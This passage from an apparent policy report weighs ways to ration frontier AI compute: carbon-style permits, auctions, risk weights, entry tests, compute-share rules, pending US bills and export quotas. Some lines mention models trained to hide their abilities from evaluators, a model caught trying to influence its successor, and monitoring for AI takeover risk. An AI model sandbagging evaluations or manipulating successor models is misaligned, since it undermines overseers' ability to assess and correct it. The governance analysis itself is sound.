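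Power companies made large profits from the free permits. When permits trade at €20 a tonne, a coal plant that emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour uses up €18 of permits per megawatt-hour. The plant's owner could sell those permits instead of running the plant, so the owner won't run it unless the electricity price covers their value, even if they were free. Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen estimated in 2006 that German and Dutch power companies passed on 60% to 100% of this cost to customers. Laboratories with free compute permits would probably raise their prices in the same way.

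The EU has required most power companies to buy their permits since 2013, and it planned to auction about 57% of all permits from 2013 to 2020. Heavy industry still received many of its permits free, because governments feared that factories would move abroad. The EU is now phasing out free permits for goods such as steel and cement and charging importers for the carbon emitted in making those goods.

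A second surplus built up despite the auctions. Factories produced less after the 2008 financial crisis, but the number of permits had been fixed for years ahead. Firms could now bank unneeded permits. By 2013 they held a surplus of about 2 billion, and the price fell below €5.

The EU responded with the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. Officials count the unused permits in circulation each year. If the count is above 833 million, they hold back some of the permits due for auction, and if it is below 400 million, they release 100 million from the reserve. At the end of 2024 the count was about 1.15 billion, so they held back 24% of it, or 276 million permits, over the following twelve months. They also cancel permits when the reserve grows too large. The reserve therefore supports the price without a set minimum, though traders find its effects hard to predict.

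The price of an EU permit passed €100 for the first time in February 2023 and was mostly between €60 and €90 in 2025. In 2024, emissions from the sectors covered were about half their 2005 level, partly because of renewable energy subsidies and weak industrial output. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the market itself had cut the EU's total emissions by 3.8% between 2008 and 2016. Permits were cheap for most of that time, but companies may have expected the price to rise. Thieves and tax fraudsters also exploited the market in its early years, which is an enforcement problem.

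A compute authority could easily repeat the EU's first mistake. Laboratories keep their compute use secret, and they would gain from overstating it before the authority set a cap. A year of compulsory reporting before the authority issued the first permits would help, as long as the reports did not determine who received permits.

### China's market without a fixed cap

China opened its national carbon market in 2021 with about 2,200 power companies, which together emit more than 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Each plant receives free permits based on its electricity output multiplied by a benchmark emission rate for its type. In the first round, the benchmark for a large conventional coal unit was 0.877 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The total number of permits had no fixed cap, because plants that generated more electricity received more permits.

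When permits cost 60 yuan, a coal plant that emits 0.90 tonnes per megawatt-hour uses 54 yuan of permits for each extra megawatt-hour. With a fixed allocation, the plant would bear that whole cost. Under the Chinese rule, it also receives 0.877 of a permit for each extra megawatt-hour, so its net cost is only 1.38 yuan. A cleaner coal plant that emits 0.80 tonnes gains 4.62 yuan. The scheme rewards efficient coal plants but gives power companies little reason to burn less coal overall. If output grows by 10% while emissions per megawatt-hour fall by 3%, total emissions rise by almost 7%.

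This design made sense for a country that wanted its economy to grow and limited how much power companies could charge. The market opened at 48 yuan a tonne, passed 100 yuan in 2024 and fell below 60 in autumn 2025. In 2025 the government added steel, cement and aluminium to the market. It plans to introduce fixed caps from 2027, beginning with industries whose emissions are fairly stable.

### How free permits invite gaming

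Giving permits in proportion to past use, known as grandfathering, is safe only if firms can no longer change the use that counts. Suppose a government announces that laboratories will receive 0.9 permits annually for the next five years for every chip-hour they use this year. An extra hour on an H100 costs $2.35 to rent. If permits are expected to sell for $1 each, that hour would earn $4.50 worth of permits, so laboratories would run empty jobs to collect them.

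The American sulphur market avoided this by using old fuel records. Old records are less useful for AI, because capacity that grows 3.4-fold a year is almost twelve times as large after two years. A laboratory founded after the period the records cover would receive no permits and have to buy them all from established rivals.

Updating the records lets firms game the allocation again. From 2013, to stop idle factories from collecting permits, the EU halved a factory's free permits if its output fell below 50% of its historical level, and cut them further at lower thresholds. In 2015, Frédéric Branger, Jean-Pierre Ponssard and colleagues estimated that cement plants had made an extra 6.4 million tonnes of clinker, the main ingredient of cement, to stay above the thresholds in 2012, when output would affect the next year's permits. This extra output, about 5% of EU production, increased emissions.

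Benchmarks based on output, as in China, reward firms for producing more of whatever the authority counts. If it counted tokens, laboratories would have reason to make their models write longer answers. In an auction, a firm can't get a cheaper permit by having used or produced more.

### Allowances for inference

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose free permits for the computing that companies use to serve customers. They leave out training because they think capping it would harm research. They want to reduce AI's environmental damage and help universities and smaller companies compete, so their scheme is not a safety measure. They estimate that OpenAI alone uses about 10^27 FLOP a year to answer 2.5 billion prompts a day.

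Each company *i* would receive an annual allowance of

*A*ᵢ = *O*ᵢ × *B* × *C*ᵢ

- *O*ᵢ is the number of FLOP the company uses.
- *B* is a benchmark for how much energy one FLOP should take.
- *C*ᵢ is an assistance factor, normally 1. The authority could raise it for a company that uses clean power, or lower it for one that broke the rules the year before.

The allowance is therefore an amount of energy. Dividing it by the energy the company actually uses per FLOP, *E*ᵢ, gives the number of FLOP it can run, *F*ᵢ.

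Suppose two companies each use 10^27 FLOP a year, the benchmark is 2 × 10^−12 joules per FLOP, and both assistance factors are 1. Each receives 2 × 10^15 joules, which is about 63 megawatts running all year. The more efficient company needs 1.6 × 10^−12 joules per FLOP, so it uses 51 megawatts and can sell the rest. The other needs 2.5 × 10^−12 joules per FLOP, so it uses 79 megawatts and has to buy another 16 megawatts.

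Bornstein and Bedi also offer a proof that companies would compute less. In their model, a company chooses its computing *x* to maximise

−*x*^(−*k*) − *ax* + *by*, where *x* + *y* ≤ *F*.

The first term is the model's error, which falls as the company uses more compute, and *k* sets how quickly it falls. Each FLOP costs *a*, the permit price per FLOP is *b*, and *y* is the number of FLOP covered by the permits the company sells, which is negative if it buys. Without permits, the best amount of compute is *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). With permits, it is *x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)), which is smaller whenever *b* is positive. Each FLOP now costs *b* more because the company could have sold the permit it used.

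The algebra is correct, but the proof treats *F* as a fixed number. In the proposed scheme *F* depends on *O*, the company's own computing, so a company that computes more receives more permits. Let θ = *BC*/*E*, the share of its energy use that the allowance covers. If *O* is the company's current computing, *F* equals θ*x*, and the best choice becomes

*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*(1 − θ)))^(1/(*k*+1))

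An inefficient company, with θ below 1, still computes less than it would without permits. A company at the benchmark computes the same amount, and an efficient company computes more. The table uses *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01.

| | θ | No scheme | Fixed allowance, as in the proof | Allowance that follows use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient company | 1.25 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| Inefficient company | 0.8 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
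| Both | | 20.0 | 14.1 | 20.7 |

Total computing rises by about 3% instead of falling by 29%. If the permit price adjusts until sales match purchases, work moves to the more efficient company, so computing rises by 0.6% while energy use falls by 1.8%.

The paper mentions the EU's practice of averaging output over two years, which would delay the extra permits and slightly weaken the effect. An authority could make the proof hold by fixing each company's allowance in advance, but growing companies would then lose the flexibility that the formula was meant to give them. Even with fixed allowances, computing falls only if permits are scarce enough to have a price, and Europe's emissions permits were not that scarce in 2007.

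Benchmarking works for steel because people want steel, and the benchmark limits the pollution from making it. AI customers want answers rather than FLOP, so a company that found a way to answer the same questions with half the FLOP would have its allowance halved too. Bornstein and Bedi cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a model of efficiency, but its best-known methods reduce the computing needed for each token. Their formula rewards efficient hardware and gives no extra permits for such methods.

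They define a credit programme as one with a baseline but no cap on the total, so emissions can still rise as the economy grows. By that definition, their own scheme is closer to a credit programme, like China's. It might also do little for the climate in Europe, where power stations already need carbon permits. If data centres used less electricity, other firms could use most of the permits this freed up, except any that the Market Stability Reserve withheld.

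### Plan A's permit auction

In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the non-profit AI Futures Project proposes auctioning permits for safety reasons. Under its Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race to superintelligence. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast, but intends its account of what would follow as a prediction. Countries would confine AI-run industry to special zones and limit growth in their production of compute and robots to fourfold a year. Permits to build either are "sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded" (quoted in Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*).

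In the scenario, the United States caps robots at 80 million and compute at 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. The government pays out most of the permit fees as a Citizen's Dividend. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* puts the dividend at $45,000 for each American adult in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. The government also sends an average of $1,200 a year to each of about 4 billion adults outside the United States and China.

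These figures are roughly consistent. With about 270 million adults, the 2032 dividend would cost $12 trillion. If the 80 million robots are the total stock, and that stock quadrupled during the year, 60 million of them are new, and their permits would also raise $12 trillion. The foreign payments add almost $5 trillion. To cover them, compute permits would have to raise about $1,300 for each new H100-equivalent. Permits would have to raise more than these totals, because only part of the fees goes to dividends.

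The cap is loose by today's standards. It allows fourfold growth a year, which is faster than the 3.4-fold growth that Epoch AI estimated for capacity at the end of 2025, so it would bind only if AI and robots had made factories much faster. If algorithms also improved sixfold a year, the compute in use could do 24 times as much work each year as the year before. Plan A therefore relies on other measures for much of its safety, including open publication of AI research and a pause in the mid-2030s once AI matches top human experts. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, describe the limit as one doubling a year. That may refer to the economy instead of the machines. Over three years, yearly doubling would allow 8-fold growth, compared with 64-fold under yearly quadrupling.

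Kokotajlo also worries about the compute that would build up under the agreement. If the agreement collapsed, a new race would start with ten or a hundred times as many chips. At fourfold annual growth, a hundredfold increase takes little more than three years. To address this, the plan would have countries destroy the data centres built since the deal. A carbon permit scheme does not have this problem, because a country that leaves it does not suddenly release the pollution it avoided.

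Growiec and colleagues treat the permits and dividend as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that pays for a basic income. They think permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because a company must buy them before it builds anything and inspectors watch the zones closely. But a small group would still own the machines under the permit scheme. They contrast this with universal basic capital, under which everyone would own a share and receive the profits directly.

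A dividend would also give voters an interest in the permit price. In the earlier cloud market, where customers want 2,000 − 200*P* chips, an authority that auctions permits for 1,000 chips raises $5,000 an hour. If it then learns that only 800 are safe, the price rises to $6, revenue falls to $4,800, and everyone's dividend falls by 4%. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, so many voters would feel even a small cut. The authority could avoid this conflict between safety and income by paying a fixed dividend and using a reserve fund to absorb changes in the permit price, as long as the fund could cover a fall like Europe's in 2006.

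The objections to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* go beyond its permits. The blogger thezvi collected them in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, and they include doubts that either the United States or China would ever agree to it. The journalist Timothy Lee found the whole scenario implausible. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued that the controls violate at least the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. thezvi considers the optimistic economic forecasts a strong objection, but one the plan could survive. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that something like the plan happens at 5% to 20%. *Plan A* itself lists the economics among the areas that need more research.

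The economic forecasts matter more for the dividend than for the cap. If growth is ordinary, robot and compute production may never reach the cap. Permits would then cost almost nothing, and there would be no dividend to pay.

The authority would also have to decide which chips need permits. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A initially exempts consumer hardware. If production of consumer chips seemed likely to reach about twice the current level, governments might require permits for them too, or have manufacturers redesign them so they can't train AI.

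### Where a FLOP differs from a tonne

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm to the climate wherever it is emitted, because it mixes into the whole atmosphere, so regulators can let firms trade permits freely regardless of who ends up with them. Free trading is harder to justify for sulphur dioxide, whose harm depends on where it is emitted, and harder still for compute, whose harm depends on how it is used. The same 10^26 FLOP could answer more than 100 billion ordinary chatbot questions or train one model more capable than any before it.

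Trade can therefore increase the danger even when the total stays the same. Suppose ten laboratories each hold permits for 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If four of them sell to a fifth, the buyer can start a run of 10^26 FLOP, five times larger than any laboratory could have started with its own permits. In a carbon market, such a sale would be a sign that permits were going where they were worth most. The per-run limit described earlier would prevent a run of this size, and the authority could also make riskier users surrender more permits for each FLOP.

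A power plant that installs a filter makes the same electricity with less sulphur, so it does less harm and needs fewer permits. A laboratory that finds a better algorithm also needs fewer permits for the same model, but the model is just as dangerous. High permit prices would encourage such research, which is welcome if the aim is to save electricity but not if it is to slow down AI.

A compute cap would also have to fall much faster than a carbon cap to offset improvements in algorithms. The EU lowers its carbon cap each year by a little over 4% of a fixed baseline, and companies complain about the pace. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, an authority would have to cut its compute cap by 83% every year to hold effective compute constant. Most of the chips already in data centres would soon stand idle, and their owners would press for a looser cap or look for ways to run the chips without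 permits.

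## Making allocation depend on safety

Auctions and tradable permits both move compute to whoever will pay most for it, whether or not the buyer can keep a dangerous model under control. An authority can test laboratories before they bid, require riskier laboratories to surrender more permits, favour safer bidders or safety research, or restrict what firms do with chips they already have. Laboratories have reasons to distort the evidence that each of these methods depends on.

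### A test before anyone may bid

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a government could make access to the newest AI chips conditional on joining an oversight scheme. Because those chips are scarce, developers would have a strong reason to join, and any who stayed out would struggle to get enough chips for a frontier training run.

An authority could run such a test as follows.

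1. The laboratory states the largest run it plans and submits its safety plan, security measures and record of incidents.
2. Evaluators test its most capable existing models, including unreleased ones, and inspect its security.
3. The authority issues a certificate that sets a maximum run size and expires after perhaps six months.
4. Auctioneers, cloud companies and the permit registry accept orders only from certificate holders.
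5. Evaluators test the new model partway through training, and the authority releases the remaining compute if the results are acceptable.

The last step is necessary because the model doesn't exist yet when the laboratory applies, and even a developer with a good record can produce something unexpectedly dangerous. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends a similar sequence for releases. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a controlled trial, then uses the results of any trial to approve or withdraw the system.

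An entry test could start from documents that California already requires, though evaluators would still have to check them. According to Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law?*, frontier developers must publish safety frameworks and the results of catastrophic risk assessments. They must also report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

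A shortage of evaluators could make the test meaningless. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, would evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so models could be released without a completed evaluation if CAISI lacked the staff to keep up. For access to compute, the authority could instead withhold a certificate until the evaluators finish. It would then have to fund them properly, or laboratories would miss auctions because of its delays.

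Laboratories could prepare for known tests without becoming safer, or train a model to hide its abilities from evaluators. A certified laboratory could also buy compute for an uncertified partner, much as DISH used two smaller companies to claim spectrum discounts. The certificate would have to cover whoever directs the work and receives the model, as well as the company that signs the contract.

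Pass-or-fail tests have another weakness. Once a laboratory expects to pass, it gains nothing in the allocation from making its models safer still.

### Permits weighted by risk

Joel Christoph proposed a more graduated method in February 2026 (Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*). A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, using their compute and signs of what the models can do, and cap the total compute for those runs. Developers would need permits, which they could trade. Independent evaluators would judge each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings would help to set its risk weight:

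permits owed = compute × weight

After a run of 10^26 FLOP, a laboratory with a weight of 0.8 would owe permits for 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and one with a weight of 1.5 would owe permits for 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Better safeguards would lower a laboratory's weight and so save it money on every run. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the scheme.

The weights also change how much compute the cap allows. If every laboratory's weight falls from 1 to 0.8, the same permits cover 25% more compute. This is reasonable if the laboratories have become safer, but if they have only learned to score better, the authority has loosened its cap by accident.

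A laboratory gains most from a lower weight when permits are expensive, which is also when the cap restricts laboratories most. If permits sell for $1 per weighted chip-hour, a laboratory that uses 100 million chip-hours saves $20 million by reducing its weight from 1 to 0.8. It would save the same amount whether it lowered its weight by improving security or by hiring consultants who knew how to satisfy the evaluators.

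Christoph acknowledges that compute is not itself a harm, that high-stakes runs would be hard to define, and that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold. He replies that imperfect pricing is better than none and that bank regulators manage similar problems with risk-weighted capital, though the banking record is less reassuring than he suggests.

### How banks lowered their own weights

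A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, mainly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first. Under the international Basel II rules, the minimum was 8% of the bank's assets after weighting for risk. A $100 million loan with a weight of 100% needed $8 million of capital, and one with a weight of 50% needed $4 million. Large banks could calculate many weights from their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default, once supervisors had approved their models.

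Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied Germany, where banks moved their loans to the new system at different times. The banks' models underestimated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new system had lower risk weights but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. Large banks gained the most and expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had kept the standard weights.

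American banks often share large loans, so Matthew Plosser and João Santos could compare different banks' estimates of the same borrower's risk. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, as one would expect if they were trying to improve their regulatory ratios.

In a 2014 study of 115 banks in 21 countries, Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche found that average risk weights fell after supervisors approved a bank's models. The fall was larger at weakly capitalised banks and where supervisors had many such banks to oversee. This evidence is suggestive, because a bank might have moved into safer lending at the same time. Honest modellers also disagree. When the Basel Committee asked banks to assess identical hypothetical portfolios in 2013, it estimated that differences in method could move a bank's capital ratio by as much as two percentage points from a benchmark of 10%.

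Regulators kept the weights but limited their effect. Under a 2017 agreement, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure that standard weights would produce. Another rule requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposure, whatever the weights. A compute authority could copy both rules by setting a minimum weight of, say, 0.75 and a separate cap on unweighted compute. With the minimum weight alone, gaming could raise total compute to at most a third above the number of permits.

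Christoph's plan avoids one of Basel II's mistakes by having outside evaluators assess laboratories, though they would still depend on records and models that the laboratories supplied. The authority could have two teams assess the same laboratory without seeing each other's work, which would reveal a lenient team just as shared loans revealed lenient banks.

A more serious problem is that nobody can check an estimated risk of catastrophe against outcomes, because a laboratory's weight could be far too low for years before anything went wrong. Banking does not have this problem. Thousands of borrowers default in an ordinary year, so researchers could compare the banks' predictions with what happened. Smaller incidents at laboratories provide some evidence, but if reporting one raises a laboratory's weight, the laboratory has a reason not to report it. The authority should therefore penalise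 concealment far more heavily than the incident itself.

### Credits and reserved hours for safety

In an auction, the authority can favour safer laboratories with a bidding credit. With a 20% credit, a certified laboratory that bids $5 a chip-hour beats a careless rival that bids $4.90, but pays only $4. The seller gives up 90 cents per chip-hour to get the safer result. The credit requires the same evidence as a risk weight, and laboratories can game it in the same ways. It also has the same limit, because the careless laboratory can still win by bidding $5.10.

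A set-aside would reserve computing hours for safety research, such as detecting deception in models. Reviewers would judge proposals, as they already do for public computers. Applicants would describe ordinary product research as safety research, and they would often be partly right, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers.

Laboratories could also accept the hours without doing any additional safety work. Suppose a laboratory runs safety experiments on 1,000 of its own chips and then wins 1,000 reserved ones. It can move the experiments to the reserved chips and use its own to train a more capable model. The authority could prevent this by requiring the laboratory to maintain its earlier level of safety work, but it would then have to audit all the laboratory's compute. It would be simpler to give the hours to universities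 and non-profits that have few other chips.

### An auction for approval

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a competition to make developers do more than the minimum. Developers would compete on safety, or on another standard such as fairness, and the prize would be approval to release a model plus a possible bonus.

The regulator announces a minimum compliance score and a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Each developer spends as much as it likes to improve its model, then submits it. Models below the minimum fail, and their developers do not recover what they spent. The regulator pairs the remaining models at random, and the developer of the better model in each pair earns the bonus. Bornstein and colleagues also propose versions with repeated pairings or a share of the bonus based on rank, so that the developer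 of the second-best model doesn't miss the whole bonus because its model was paired with the best.

The best amount for a developer to spend is

*b* = *p* + *vF*(*v*) − ∫₀ᵛ *F*(*z*) d*z*

where *p* is the cost of reaching the minimum, *v* is what the bonus is worth to the developer, and *F*(*z*) is the share of competitors that value the bonus at *z* or less. Suppose the minimum costs $10 million to reach, and competitors' values for the bonus are spread evenly between zero and $4 million. A developer that values the bonus at $3 million has a 75% chance of winning it and spends $11.125 million. If the regulator offered no bonus, the developer would spend exactly $10 million.

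According to the paper's abstract, the auction raises compliance by 20% and participation by 15%. Both figures are relative to a regulator that sets the same minimum but offers no bonus, and they come from calculations about hypothetical developers whose values follow one of two assumed distributions. The detailed results give the gains as "upwards of" those amounts, depending on how much the minimum costs. The 20% is an increase in spending on compliance, so it does not mean that models became 20% safer.

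In the paper's one experiment with real AI models, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers to identify gender from photographs. When they increased the minority group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates fell from 22.55 to 9.38. Balanced data is expensive to collect, so this result supports the assumption that better compliance costs more, but the experiment does not test the auction.

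The participation figure also has a simpler explanation, which is that the auction offers developers a bonus and the comparison scheme does not. A flat subsidy for every model that passed would attract more developers too, but unlike the auction's competition, it would give them no reason to exceed the minimum.

An authority could use compute as the bonus, for example by letting the safer laboratory in each pair choose its chips first. But the design assumes that spending reliably raises the score and that the score measures what the regulator cares about. If laboratories can raise the score without reducing the danger, the competition will make them spend more on ways to do this.

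### Rules for chips a firm already has

All these methods affect who gets new compute. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested rules for the compute that frontier companies already control. Each company would use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable.

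A laboratory with 500,000 H100s would have to use 350,000 for customers and 125,000 for safety, leaving 25,000. The earlier training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP would take about five days on all 500,000 chips and 104 days on the remaining 25,000. The laboratory could keep earning money from its existing models during that time.

Auditors with the same access as employees would check the shares. The AI Futures Project expects some companies to use customers to get around the rule. An outside firm could use a frontier company's model to generate training data and sell it back, or the company could train on records of its customers' conversations. The group would therefore forbid frontier companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data from outside use. Auditors would also look for customers that the company secretly funds.

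The safety share has the same definition problem as a set-aside. Most research improves both safety and capability, and the company knows far more about its research than the regulator does. The AI Futures Project would avoid this problem by making companies publish the results and most of the code from research done with the safety share. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would fund the work alone and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

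A publication requirement might also discourage researchers from testing safety methods on their company's best models if it forced them to reveal how those models work, and the research would then be less relevant. The proposal would allow approved redactions and start with a safety share of about 5%, rising to 25% once the rules seemed to work. A company could also meet its quota by donating compute to safety non-profits.

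Publication removes the reward for secret capability research without rewarding good safety research. A company could repeat old experiments on a larger scale and publish the dull results, which would resemble the empty jobs at Ai2. Donations look like a better option for a company with few ideas of its own, because the recipients have a reason to use the chips well.

The AI Futures Project modelled the effect of the two shares, starting when AI can fully automate software engineering. It assumed that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so progress would continue as if companies had 10% for capabilities work. The group concluded that the rule would allow much more time to prepare for superintelligence, but that most of the extra time would come while AI capabilities were still relatively low. It would prefer to have that time later,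 when mistakes are more dangerous and AI is better able to help with safety research.

A limit set as a fixed share also weakens as the laboratory grows. If the laboratory's chips increase 3.4-fold a year, the 5% will be as large as its entire original stock in about two and a half years, even if algorithms don't improve. An authority that wanted a lasting limit would have to keep reducing the share or cap the total.

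Under an alternative in the same proposal, companies could use an AI model for their own AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress less than the compute shares would at first, but more at higher capability levels. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

### Limiting the risk itself

The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly and regards compute shares as a substitute. Under its preferred system, several outside assessors would have employee-level access to each company and estimate the chance that the company's operations would lead to an irreversible AI takeover in a given period. The government would average the estimates, giving each assessor the same weight at every company, and require the result to stay below a limit.

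The group gives 1% a month as an example limit. It supposes that the chance of takeover is 75% if development proceeds at full speed, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. Three companies that each ran an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months would produce a combined risk of 42%. If the limit slowed development so that it took 30 months instead, each company would have to stay below about 0.6% a month to keep the combined risk to 40%.

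This is an extraordinarily high risk to permit, as the AI Futures Project itself says. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But a risk limit would reward precautions that a compute share would not. A company could meet the limit by using a less efficient but safer type of model, or by withdrawing a model it had caught trying to influence its successor.

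The group considers this version ideal if run well, but also the hardest to run. Nobody has shown that assessors can tell a monthly risk of 1% from one of 3%. Compute shares seem the better choice for an authority that has to act soon, because an auditor can check them against records.

### Who judges, and who can pay

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, finds little consensus on which harms AI regulation should address. This lack of consensus is most damaging to risk weights and the auction for approval, because both reduce safety to a single number, so someone has to decide how much good protection against theft makes up for weak protection against misuse. An entry test can avoid that trade-off by setting a separate minimum for each, and people who disagree about the largest danger may still agree on several minimum precautions.

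Laboratories will try to influence whoever judges them. In October 2026 a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked to the press. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than an existing proposal and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. This is one journalist's reading of a draft, but a company that asks for regulation still has an interest in its content.

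Several arrangements could reduce the assessors' dependence on laboratories. The Foundation for American Innovation would have CAISI develop the measurements while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the first assessments itself, because there is no independent private market for them yet. Private assessors could take over gradually, with government approval. The Institute for Security and Technology also thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. If private firms do the assessments, the authority should choose the assessor and pay it from a common fund, so that a laboratory can't shop for a lenient one.

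However, government assessment makes political favouritism easier. An official who wants to punish a company can find reasons to raise its risk weight, and the company may be unable to prove bias. The AI Futures Project sees less room for favouritism as an advantage of compute shares, which apply equally to every frontier company. Politics can also influence risk weights in banking. European rules let banks treat Greek government bonds as risk-free, but private holders lost more than half of the bonds' face value in 2012. Publishing the reasons for each decision and allowing appeals would help, although some evidence would have to stay secret for security.

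Audits also favour large firms. If an audit costs $5 million, it adds 5 cents per chip-hour for a laboratory that uses 100 million chip-hours and $5 per chip-hour for a start-up that uses a million. An authority can exempt small developers or pay for their audits from auction revenue. Exemptions need a sensible threshold, and by Kaplan's account the common one of 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Even a start-up should be audited if it wants to train a dangerous model, so paying for the audit seems safer than waiving it.

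The remaining objection is that a rich but careless laboratory can pay to proceed. If compute is worth $8 an hour to it and permits sell for $1, raising its weight from 1 to 2 won't stop it. Letting it proceed is acceptable if the charge covers the harm it may cause and those harmed can be compensated, but a catastrophe may leave nobody to compensate. Guerreiro and colleagues also show that a tax on risk falls short when developers' beliefs about the danger differ and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs. A developer that is sure its model is harmless will expect a large profit from it and pay the tax.

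Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, offer a way to combine payment with a fixed limit. In their scheme for controlling AI agents already in use, people affected by an agent contribute money for or against it. If the agent wins enough support, it receives an amount of compute equal to

min(Γ, ρ)

where ρ rises with net support and Γ is a safety ceiling that evaluators set. No contribution can raise Γ. Chandra and colleagues consider a market unsuitable for catastrophic or irreversible harm, where the ceiling has to decide.

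The same principle works for laboratories. An entry test would set the largest run each laboratory may attempt, and laboratories could buy compute only for runs within their limits. Risk weights could then reward further precautions without letting a laboratory buy its way past a failed test.

### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, no American law made access to compute depend on passing a safety test of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals on frontier AI that were then before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

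| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised bill | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who would test models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What the regulator could control | Release of models it finds dangerous, without binding federal safety standards | Release of any advanced model, which would need approval | Internal use and release, under government standards; growth in capabilities; development inputs; human oversight |

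Independent verification organisations are outside bodies that would check developers under a regime the government oversees. The FRONTIER Act would mainly produce information that an entry test could use. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version required an annual independent audit, public registration and a report on each new frontier model. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, that version required any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish reports and disclose incidents, but the audit applied only to developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

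The MONITOR Act would require a licence to release a model, by which point the developer would already have used the compute to train it. The risk of being refused a licence could still discourage an unsafe training run, since the developer would lose the revenue. It would do less to restrain a laboratory that mainly wanted the model for its own research.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to allocating compute. CAISI could require companies to observe limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input, so this wording would probably allow a cap on each company's development compute. It might not allow CAISI to order a company to use 70% of its chips to serve customers, but limiting development to 30% would have much the same effect. The bill would also include civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger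 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

None of the three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would set up auctions, tradable permits or risk weights, so a scheme that used these would probably need further legislation. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In a September letter to senators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had asked for compulsory, independent audits.

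## Dividing compute between countries

The bills before Congress concern laboratories in the United States, but the American government also uses administrative rationing to decide how much frontier compute many other countries can get. Its export rules cover the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American technology. Washington can't order TSMC to serve one buyer before another, but it can forbid a shipment. Exporters apply to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can refuse a licence however much the buyer would pay.

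### The Diffusion Rule's quotas

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies based in the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could install chips in any of those places without a quota. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally refuse licences to export chips to China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule capped exports to the remaining countries, roughly 120 of them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

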